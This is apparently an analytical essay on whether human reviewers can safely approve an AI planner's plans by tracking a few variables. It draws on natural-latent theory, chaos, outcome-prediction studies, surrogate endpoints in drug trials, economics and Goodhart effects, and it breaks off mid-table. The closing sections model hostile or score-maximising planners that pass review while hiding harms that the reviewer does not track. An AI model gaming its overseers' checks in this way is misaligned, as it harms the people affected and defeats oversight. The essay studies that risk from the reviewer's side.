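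The detail can be ignored only because the crews keep restoring the mix. If a plan stops the repairs, about two thirds of the plants are fragile within a year, and the old forecast is far too low. Simon and Ando's result applies to a system whose links don't change. A plan can break a strong link, as it does here, or strengthen a weak one, for example by making two banks that rarely dealt with each other depend on the same loans.

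### Natural latents

Wentworth's early theorems established little about finite systems, which is a limitation here because there are only finitely many windows. A later version handles finite systems better. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one person's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another person's model of the same world. The two people, Alice and Bob, explain what they observe using latent variables, which are quantities that neither observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. For two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

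- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Anyone can work out Λ from either part alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives almost the same value. It also mediates, because collisions scramble the molecules' motions, so two chunks that are far enough apart have nothing in common except their temperature.

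The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the parts, and a possibly different latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. The proof of the exact case starts by fixing Λ, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), the two ways of working out Λ′, are also independent. But they always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

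If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same two parts, translation is guaranteed: Alice's latent is redundant, so Bob's determines it, whatever the rest of his model looks like. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates, or X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

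Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. If mediation fails by ε₁ and redundancy by ε₂, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known is at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In the worked example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and records each batch's median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Beforehand, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, since they are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches nearly always agree on it. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which have a prior probability of about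 6%. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves that figure.

Wentworth and Lorell also describe a case close to Simon and Ando's, in which part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The part that stays the same should then be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end of the period. With the crews at work, "running or failed" fits this description for a single plant over ten weeks. The plant will almost certainly still be running, and its present condition is almost no help in predicting its condition ten weeks later. If the repairs stop, a fragile plant stays fragile, so "running or failed" no longer mediates between the plant's condition at the start and its condition at the end.

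### From a shared concept to an approved plan

A reviewer can apply the theorem by treating themselves as Alice and the planner as Bob. If a tracked variable is a natural latent and the planner's latents mediate, the planner's model determines the variable's value, however strange the rest of the model is. The reviewer's questions about that variable therefore have answers in the planner's terms. This result is valuable to anyone who feared that a powerful planner might use concepts with no connection to ours, but it falls well short of justifying approval of a plan.

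Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to the variables they observe, X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about much else. Still, the reviewer consults the planner because the planner knows more, and the two are most likely to disagree about what an unfamiliar plan will do. They may well agree about past records, but those cover ordinary cases.

Observers must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, because the choice can change which information is redundant. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. An observer can tell the side from either particle, so that information is redundant. Physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles instead. The physical situation is the same, but the redundancy is gone because an observer can't necessarily tell the side from the distance.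 Wentworth answers that physical influences travel locally, which gives observers a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches of space and time. That is a good answer for gases and gears, but it is less clear what the neighbouring patches are in a legal system or a market.

Even when both sides agree on the parts, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either part and also accounts for all the dependence between them. Take two banks, each in trouble half the time, whose conditions match 90% of the time. Every combination of conditions is possible, so nothing about the second bank's condition follows with certainty from the first's. The first bank's condition accounts for all the dependence, but someone who sees only the second bank is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant can be worked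 out from either bank, but it explains none of the 0.53 bits of dependence. Either choice is therefore off by about half of the one bit of information in each bank's condition. Imperfect correlations like this one are common in economic and social data.

A natural latent may also leave out what the reviewer cares about. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time almost always have the same median, so the median translates well between models. But someone who loses a pound on every tail expects to lose £400 on a thousand flips of the first coin and £100 on the second. The problem is more serious when the reviewer cares about deaths. A reviewer may be able to estimate the underlying death rate in one group of hospitals from the records of another group, if the same conditions prevail in both, but can't use those records to detect forty extra deaths at a single hospital on the other side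 of the country. The rate may be a natural latent across hospitals, but the number of deaths is not. A reviewer who tracked only what every hospital's records had in common would therefore miss a plan that harmed patients at one of them.

Interventions can also make a summary stop working. The tests for causal models described earlier require two models to agree about deliberate changes, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement only about observations. Suppose somebody slides an insulating partition into the gas container and heats one side. You can no longer infer the temperature of one half from the other, and the gas as a whole no longer has a single temperature. Each half's temperature is still a good summary of that half, but the reviewer has to know about the partition to start tracking two temperatures instead of one.

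The theorem also doesn't show how to extract the variable. Bob's latent can determine Alice's even when it is impractical to work out one from the other, just as a well-encrypted letter contains text that can't practically be read without the key. Wentworth agrees that the early results ignored how minds encode their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell write that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A reviewer would have to do this with a planner whose internal workings may be very hard to read, and would need some reason to believe the answers.

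The guarantee may also fail in the opposite direction. The planner's natural latents have counterparts in the reviewer's model only if the reviewer's variables mediate between the parts in question. If the reviewer's model leaves out a common cause, those variables don't mediate, and the planner may have a simple, important concept that the reviewer can't express.

### Chaos hides detail from those who cannot control it

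Chaos is the main physical reason to expect that only a few quantities remain predictable. Wentworth's example on AXRP is a table of billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction. If an uncertainty of one nanometre about a ball's position grows at the same rate, it reaches about a metre after thirty collisions, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. After that, an observer can say almost nothing about where the ball is, but the total energy is the same as at the start.

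This is the strongest case for convergence. An observer with instruments twice as precise can follow the ball for one more collision, but after that has to rely on the energy like everyone else. Short of a nearly perfect simulation of the whole table, extra intelligence hardly helps with long-range prediction, so a very capable planner and a modest reviewer would use the same summary.

That argument depends on what the observer wants to predict. Someone who wants to know how warm the table will get needs only the energy. Whether one of the balls will knock over a glass depends on differences of a nanometre, which can't be worked out from the energy. Chaos makes those differences unpredictable to distant observers, but it also increases their effect on the outcome.

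If nobody interferes with the table, a reviewer can use past games to estimate the probability that the glass breaks. That estimate no longer holds if the planner can choose the rare starting positions that break the glass. Wentworth points out in the interview that the uncertainty comes from the limits of an observer's measurements, so a planner with better instruments than the reviewer will be less uncertain.

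Chaos limits the planner too. To choose where a ball will be after sixty collisions using only one initial push, the planner would have to place it more precisely than a thousandth of the width of a proton. A planner that can correct the ball every ten collisions has a much easier task. Errors grow only about a thousandfold between corrections, so an accuracy of a hundredth of a millimetre keeps the ball within a centimetre of its intended path. The corrections need very little energy, so a reviewer who tracks energy would hardly notice them. A reviewer therefore has much better grounds for ignoring fine detail when nobody can measure and adjust it while the plan is running. That is currently a fair assumption for the weather, but not for a trading system or a computer network.

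### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The third claim, about other minds, is largely empirical, and the evidence Wentworth and Lorell cite for it is indirect. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the likely candidates for its meaning. In a rough calculation for AXRP, Wentworth said that if an image consists of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for deciding which images contain an apple, too many for a child to find the right one by elimination. Neural networks also contain much structure that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge parts of separately trained networks into one that works. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a common representation of the world.

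In a more direct test in 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the numerical codes that different language models assign to texts, without any matched pairs to learn from. The translations preserved much of the texts' meaning, even between models with different architectures and training data. This would be very hard if the models organised meaning in unrelated ways. But all the models had learned from human writing, so the similarity may come from that writing rather than from the physical world.

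Minds can perform well without sharing concepts. Wentworth himself points out that a system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, and behave perfectly with nothing recognisable in between. He expects the pressure towards common concepts to come from learning processes that favour solutions that still work after small changes to the data or the system's parameters. That is plausible, but convergence would then depend on how people train the system. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained on the same small mathematical tasks learned different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

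A simpler explanation for the convergence researchers see is that today's systems learn mostly from photographs, text and computer code that people produced. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, photographers choose scenes that interest them, and writers use human categories. Networks with similar built-in biases toward simple solutions would probably find similar patterns in such data, whether or not those patterns are the only good way to describe the world. A system trained only on protein structures or simulations of galaxies might organise its knowledge quite differently. Pooling all the data might not produce a single scheme either, because physicists use different concepts at different scales. Even temperature, the favourite example, corresponds to one thing in a gas of molecules and another in radiation.

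Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that temperature is useful in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the system is made of. This seems right, but it is stronger evidence that good summaries exist than that every capable mind will pay attention to the same ones. If the definition is loose enough to include windows as well as energy, there are probably a great many natural concepts, and which of them a system uses may depend on its training and goals.

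A reviewer might not need to settle that argument. If planners learn from human data, their concepts may overlap with the reviewer's for that reason alone, and the overlap would be just as useful. But it would be less secure, because developers can change how planners are trained. For example, if a planner learned to run a power grid from years of sensor readings and its own trial and error, its concepts might draw little on human descriptions of grids.

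Most tests of convergence also compare systems on ordinary inputs, where systems that have learned different rules can score alike. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained many copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of the training, and they did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences. But some did far better than others on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

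## How well have a few variables predicted human outcomes?

Nobody can check an exact merging condition on a city or a hospital ward, but researchers can compare predictions from a handful of variables with predictions from thousands. Sometimes they can also change one of the variables and see which group lives longer. The studies of children's school grades and repeat offending forecast ordinary cases, while those of heart drugs, cancer drugs and taxes involve interventions.

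### Forecasting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. Interviewers questioned the mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and visited homes to test the children and observe the neighbourhood. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine.

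The task was to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Contestants saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. In the end 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each entry by

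R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

A score of 0 means an entry predicted no better than the training-data average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was about 2.5% smaller.

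The organisers also built a benchmark with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best of the 160 entries predicted only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many predicted worse.

The model with four variables nearly matched the models with thousands because both predicted badly, and neither is sufficient for anyone who needs to know what will happen to a particular family. The similar results show only that the extra 12,938 variables did little to improve the predictions of the people who tried to use them.

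The models' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Agreement among all 160 models would not have shown a reviewer that the predictions were accurate, because the teams had all used the same data and missed the same things. Much of the error came from families in which something unusual had happened. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 paper on measuring predictive accuracy, notes that the R² scores are hard to compare because only 6% of the training families had experienced eviction, compared with 21% for a layoff and 23% for job training. A model that predicted no evictions would be right for 94% of those families but would not help anyone prevent evictions.

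To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. They split the expected squared error into two parts. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded variables and f(X) the prediction. Then

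E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Prediction error has two parts. The first exists because children with identical records still turn out differently, and no algorithm can remove it without new variables. The second is learning error, the difference between the prediction and the true average for children with the same record.

The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy the researchers call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term for which he reported his grades, he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. The move happened after all the measurements used for the prediction. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. For a girl called Hennessey, the algorithm predicted 2.71, but she reported 1.25. At age nine, she had answered in the survey that she was "not very close"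 to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The survey's categories hid this detail, so the algorithm could not distinguish her from other children who had picked the same answer.

Recording more variables reduces the first part of the error but tends to increase the second. Even if every variable were yes-or-no, 12,942 of them would allow 2^12,942 different records, and the contestants had the grades of only 2,121 children to learn from. A small model can therefore predict about as well as a large one even when the omitted variables matter, because there are too few cases to learn how those variables relate to the outcome. This weakens the contest's lesson for a reviewer, since a planner with far more data might be able to use details that the 160 teams could not.

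Richer data may also improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Cognitive ability and education are quite different from an eviction or a layoff, so the result doesn't overturn the Challenge's findings, but it suggests that outcomes there were hard to predict partly because of what the survey recorded. The paper also cautions that successful prediction doesn't explain what connects the essays with the outcomes.

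### Two variables against a commercial risk score

US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions they are asked after arrest, including how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice who read short descriptions of the defendants. A statistical model that used only two variables, age and number of prior convictions, was also as accurate as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

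*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with human participants and largely confirmed its results. On 1,000 cases from the same Florida data, COMPAS was right 65% of the time, people who received feedback after each guess were right 64% of the time, and a simple statistical model using five facts about each defendant was right 68% of the time. Police rearrested 48% of the defendants within two years, so always guessing "no rearrest" would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS was 13 percentage points better than that, but wrong for about one defendant in three. The simple model did as well as COMPAS, though neither did well. Both also predict rearrest, which is only a proxy for crime, since some offenders escape arrest and some arrests are mistaken.

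Lin and colleagues' figures for violent crime show how a high accuracy score can mislead. Only 11% of the defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, so predicting no violence from anybody would be 89% accurate. COMPAS and the simple model each reached that same 89%. People overestimated the risk and did worse, reaching 83% with feedback and 60% without it.

The researchers then used two other sets of cases, for which they had ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts hardly improved yes-or-no predictions. Few people in these groups had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best prediction was nearly always "no", with or without the extra facts. But the extra facts did help the statistical model rank people by risk. In one group, where 9% later returned to prison, the half it ranked riskiest contained 80% of those who returned. A random half would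 contain 50%, and the half that human guessers picked contained 58%. Five variables may therefore be enough for a court that wants a yes or no, but an agency deciding whom to supervise may need more.

Poor predictions can still be useful if the alternative is worse. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model could cut pretrial detention by 40% without any increase in crime. The improvement would come from sorting people better than judges do, which doesn't require changing the variables the model uses. A court could not reduce crime by erasing old convictions, even though that would lower many people's risk scores, because a variable that helps predict rearrest isn't necessarily a cause that anyone can usefully remove.

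### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors once made a mistake of this kind with a variable they could change, the number of premature ventricular beats. These are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly from a failure of the heart's rhythm. Doctors naturally supposed that the extra beats set off the fatal rhythm, so a drug that suppressed them should save lives. Such drugs existed, and a portable recorder could count the beats, so a doctor could see within days whether a drug was suppressing them.

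According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a sustained form of rapid heartbeat. By then, safety data had linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented sudden death.

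*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, describes the comparison, which covered 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators randomly assigned 755 of them to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Those patients' risk of death from a rhythm disturbance was 3.6 times that of the placebo group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9), and their risk of death from any cause was 2.5 times as high (1.6 to 4.5).

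The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that disturbances of heart rhythm and blood supply were about equally common in both groups but killed more often in patients on the drugs. A continuation of the trial with a third drug, moricizine, ended in 1992 for a similar reason. A 2025 review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, reports that researchers attributed the excess deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply from patients' earlier heart attacks. The drugs block the channels that carry sodium into heart cells, which alters electrical conduction throughout the heart. In a damaged heart this could cause death in a way that tracking the extra beats did not detect.

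Extra beats could predict death well even if a drug that eliminates them makes death more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of untreated patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. A reviewer who tracks only the beats would expect a drug that eliminates them to cut the death rate from 4% to 2%. If the drug also adds 8 percentage points of risk in some other way, the true rate is 10%, two and a half times the rate without treatment.

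Both reviews criticize guidelines for applying the finding to forms of heart disease that the trial didn't cover. Few patients in the trial had received procedures to restore blood flow to the heart (19% had had a coronary artery widened, and 19% had had bypass surgery). The trial shows that counting extra beats was an inadequate way to judge these drugs in these patients. This disproves the general rule that fewer extra beats mean fewer deaths, but it doesn't establish how dangerous flecainide is for other patients.

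### When can a substitute stand in for survival?

Medical researchers call the thing that matters to patients, such as survival, the true endpoint, and call a measurement that replaces it a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let Z be the treatment, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ(t) the rate of death at time t among those still alive. The main requirement, as *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, sets it out, is

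λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)).

This means that a doctor who knows a patient's surrogate history learns nothing more about the patient's risk of death by finding out which treatment the patient received. Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The surrogate must carry some information about the death rate, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must also change the average risk of death.

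Extra heartbeats fail the main requirement in the invented example. Among patients with few extra beats, the risk is 2% on placebo and 10% on the drug, so knowing the treatment matters a great deal even when the count is the same. Total cholesterol fails for a related reason, because treatments can produce the same total by changing different components.

Prentice's criterion is hard to meet, because one side effect on survival that bypasses the surrogate is enough to violate it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes it as important as a concept but of limited use in practice. Checking it requires a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the deaths, and researchers who have such a trial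 no longer need the surrogate for that treatment. The check's practical value is for later treatments, and it depends on how closely they resemble the earlier ones. Finding no leftover effect of treatment in a small trial is also weak evidence that the criterion holds, because a small trial can miss a large effect.

The 2024 guideline also describes principal stratification, which compares what would happen to the same people under each treatment. It requires "causal necessity", meaning that a treatment can affect survival only if it also affects the surrogate. This is closer to what a reviewer wants to know about a plan, because it concerns the plan's effects rather than patterns among patients with the same reading. But nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug, so the approach relies on assumptions that a trial can't fully check.

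### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Regulators still use surrogates because waiting for survival data delays patients' access to new drugs. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval pathway has allowed it to approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. For cancer, the common surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30% and the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, according to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*.

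*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) followed cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 found a significant effect on overall survival, the outcome that the surrogate measures used for approval were supposed to predict. Only 35 of the trials reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant benefit.

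More than a third of the drugs may have prolonged life, because a trial can miss a real gain in survival if the trial is short or small, or if patients in the comparison group later take the new drug. In the same count, 98 of the trials could be rated on a broader scale of clinical benefit, and 46 scored high, 29 intermediate and 23 low. The surrogates evidently picked out many useful drugs. Someone deciding on a single drug would like a guarantee that it will make patients live longer, and the surrogates were much less reliable for that.

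Provisional approval also depends on someone completing the later check. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, published in December 2025, reports that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier analysis of cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012. The FDA had based 67% of them on a surrogate, and after a median of several years on the market, most of those drugs had either an unknown effect on survival or no demonstrated gain. A reviewer who approves a plan on tracked variables and intends to check the real outcome later needs a way to make sure that check happens.

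### When a few elasticities are enough

Economists can judge some policies from very few measurements, and they can explain why those are enough. *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (Chetty, 2009) reviewed formulas that express a policy's effect on people's welfare in terms of a few measured responses, so that the analyst need not estimate a complete model of everyone's preferences. The responses are usually elasticities, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%.

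The simplest example is a tax on one good. Let t be the tax per unit, x the quantity sold and W total welfare in money, counting both the buyers' gains and the tax revenue. If sellers' prices stay put, the effect of a small rise in the tax is

dW/dt = t × dx/dt.

On every unit that people still buy, the buyer loses exactly what the treasury gains, so those two terms cancel and only the units people stop buying remain. A buyer who gives up a unit because of a tiny price rise was almost indifferent about it, so the buyer loses almost nothing, while the treasury loses the tax t on that unit.

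Suppose a good costs £4 plus £1 tax, and people buy a million units a year. The government adds 10p to the tax and sales fall by 20,000. The price has risen 2% and sales have fallen 2%, so the elasticity is −1. The welfare loss under the formula is £1 × 20,000 = £20,000. In a full calculation that assumes straight-line demand, buyers lose £99,000 and the treasury gains £78,000, for a net loss of £21,000. The analyst doesn't need to know who stopped buying, what they bought instead or why they liked the good.

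The approximation gets worse as the tax change gets larger. If the government added £1 instead of 10p and demand still followed the same line, sales would fall by 200,000 and the formula would give a loss of £200,000, against a true loss of £300,000. The formula also works only if buyers judge their own interests well, the good harms nobody else, and the tax doesn't worsen or reduce distortions in other markets. It would miss the main reason for taxing cigarettes, for example. Within those limits, the case for tracking a single response rests on an argument about how people choose, which is a much better foundation than a record of successful forecasts.

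### When the policy changes what people expect

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) attacked the use of forecasting models to compare policies. Lucas did not dispute that large statistical models of the economy were then predicting the near future well, but he argued that their success was no evidence about what a new policy would do. The models summarised how people had behaved, but a new policy can change what people expect and therefore how they behave.

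His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. In his version, each seller sees the price of their own product but can't tell at once whether other prices have risen too. When inflation is higher than expected, sellers partly mistake it for stronger demand for what they sell, and they produce more. A simplified version with invented numbers is

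output above trend (in %) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

While people expect 2% inflation, output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in years with none. A statistician would find that each extra point of inflation steadily goes with half a percent of extra output, and could forecast from this successfully for years. If the government then holds inflation at 6% to keep output high, the statistician's model predicts output 2% above trend for as long as the policy lasts. But people come to expect 6%, so the term in brackets falls to zero and output returns to trend, with inflation three times as high as before.

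Adding one variable, expected inflation, fixes the model in this example. Lucas's argument therefore counts against relying on a relationship between two quantities when the plan will change something that relationship depends on, not against small models in general. It also does not establish how much such relationships usually shift. Keynesian economists questioned whether changed expectations explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and they tried to test for the shifts in behaviour that the argument implies.

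Lucas did calculate a size for another case, a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms regard any credit as permanent. A permanent credit makes equipment cheaper for good, so firms want somewhat more of it. A temporary one gives them an additional reason to buy now, before it goes. Let q be the probability that a credit appears next year if there is none today, and p the probability that an existing credit continues. The increase in the equipment firms want when the credit switches on is then proportional to

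1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ the yearly rate at which equipment wears out. With the values Lucas used, r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the result is as follows.

| What firms expect of the credit | q | p | Value of the expression | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once it comes | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
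| On and off in alternate years | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | 6.9 |

Lucas assumed that firms adjust within a year and thought that more realistic delays would probably lower the 4.5 figure somewhat. Even so, an analyst who used firms' response to a permanent credit to predict their response to a temporary one would be wrong by a large factor.

Chetty and Lucas can both be right because they use measured responses to predict different kinds of change. A small rise in a familiar tax barely changes how people view the tax system, so the response economists measured last time is a fair guide to the next one. A new rule can change how people interpret the same tax or credit, and then the old response no longer applies. This can happen even when the change is small. In Lucas's calculation, the ratio is 4.5 for a credit of either 10% or 0.1%, because both effects shrink in proportion. A reviewer who wants to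 rely on a measured response should therefore check both that the proposed change is small and that the people affected will see it as the same kind of change as those measured before.

Lucas was fairly hopeful that economists could assess stable rules that people understand. He was much less hopeful about policies that work by fooling people. For those, he wrote, it would be unclear how to apply even a correct theory of how people plan their spending, and the old statistical relationships would be no more reliable. A reviewer has little basis for predicting the effects of a plan that works only while the people affected don't understand it.

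## What changes when an optimiser picks the plan?

Doctors prescribed flecainide because it suppressed extra heartbeats, but they were choosing among a handful of drugs. A planner may compare millions of plans on the variables a reviewer tracks, so the top-scoring plan is more likely to be one whose score in the coarse model is too high. How much harm this does depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that would pass review.

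### Three kinds of planner

Suppose a reviewer approves any plan whose tracked score is in the top half of the candidates. An indifferent planner ignores the consequences the reviewer doesn't track and submits one of the passing plans at random. A score-maximising planner also ignores those consequences, but it selects much more strongly on the tracked score, submitting the plan that scores highest. A hostile planner knows the untracked consequences and submits the worst plan that will pass.

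To compare them, give each plan a tracked score and an untracked benefit, and let both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the correlation between them be −0.3, perhaps because plans that save more money tend to be slightly worse for staff safety. Among plans with a tracked score of t, the average untracked benefit is then −0.3t. If the planner takes the best of N plans by tracked score, the expected untracked benefit is

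−0.3 × M_N,

where M_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from the bell curve. For ten plans M_N is 1.54, so the expected loss is 0.46 standard deviations. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula

M_N ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

For a thousand plans this is 3.24, and the expected loss is 0.97. If the correlation is zero, the expected loss is zero no matter how many plans the planner compares. The table gives the expected untracked loss for all three planners, in standard deviations.

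| Planner | Correlation −0.3, 10 plans | Correlation −0.3, 1,000 plans | Zero correlation, 10 plans | Zero correlation, 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Score-maximising | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The indifferent planner's loss hardly changes with the number of plans. The score-maximising planner's loss grows, but slowly. It doubles between ten plans and a thousand, and is still only about 1.5 with a million. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N selection, uses the standard result that M_N never exceeds √(2 ln N).

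The hostile planner does far more damage than the score-maximising one, and it can do so even when the tracked score is unrelated to the untracked benefit, because a thousand plans will include some very bad ones that pass. Evidence that the two are unrelated is therefore reassuring about a score-maximising planner but almost worthless against a hostile one. A planner can also act like the hostile one without malice, for example by cancelling maintenance because that is the cheapest way to keep every plant running.

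The score-maximising planner's choice from a thousand plans is 3.24 better than average on the tracked score and 0.97 worse on the untracked benefit. If the two matter equally, people are much better off with this plan than with a random one. A random plan would be better only if the untracked benefit mattered more than about 3.3 times as much as the tracked score.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a result about a score that equals the true goal plus an error, where goal and error are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected value of the goal rises without limit as the score does, even if goal and error are negatively correlated.

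### A good score can fail at the top

That result relies on the bell curve holding among the very best plans, where data are scarcest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the reference scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts against a bell curve and found systematic departures, particularly at the extremes.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) drops the bell curve altogether. Rank all possible plans by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value of plans at rank u. The expected true value of the best of N plans is then

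V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) puts more weight on the top ranks as N grows. The score matters here only through Q, so a reviewer who knew the average true value at every rank could work out in advance whether harder selection would help.

Q is hard to learn for the highest-scoring plans. Suppose the top 1% of plans owe their rank to an error in the coarse model. A randomly chosen plan has a 1% chance of being one of them. That chance rises to about 10% for the best of ten random plans and 63% for the best of a hundred, and the best of a thousand is almost certain to be one. A reviewer who tests the model on fifty random plans has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

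A high correlation between score and true value doesn't rule this out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a system can choose among three answers to a question, and each answer's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
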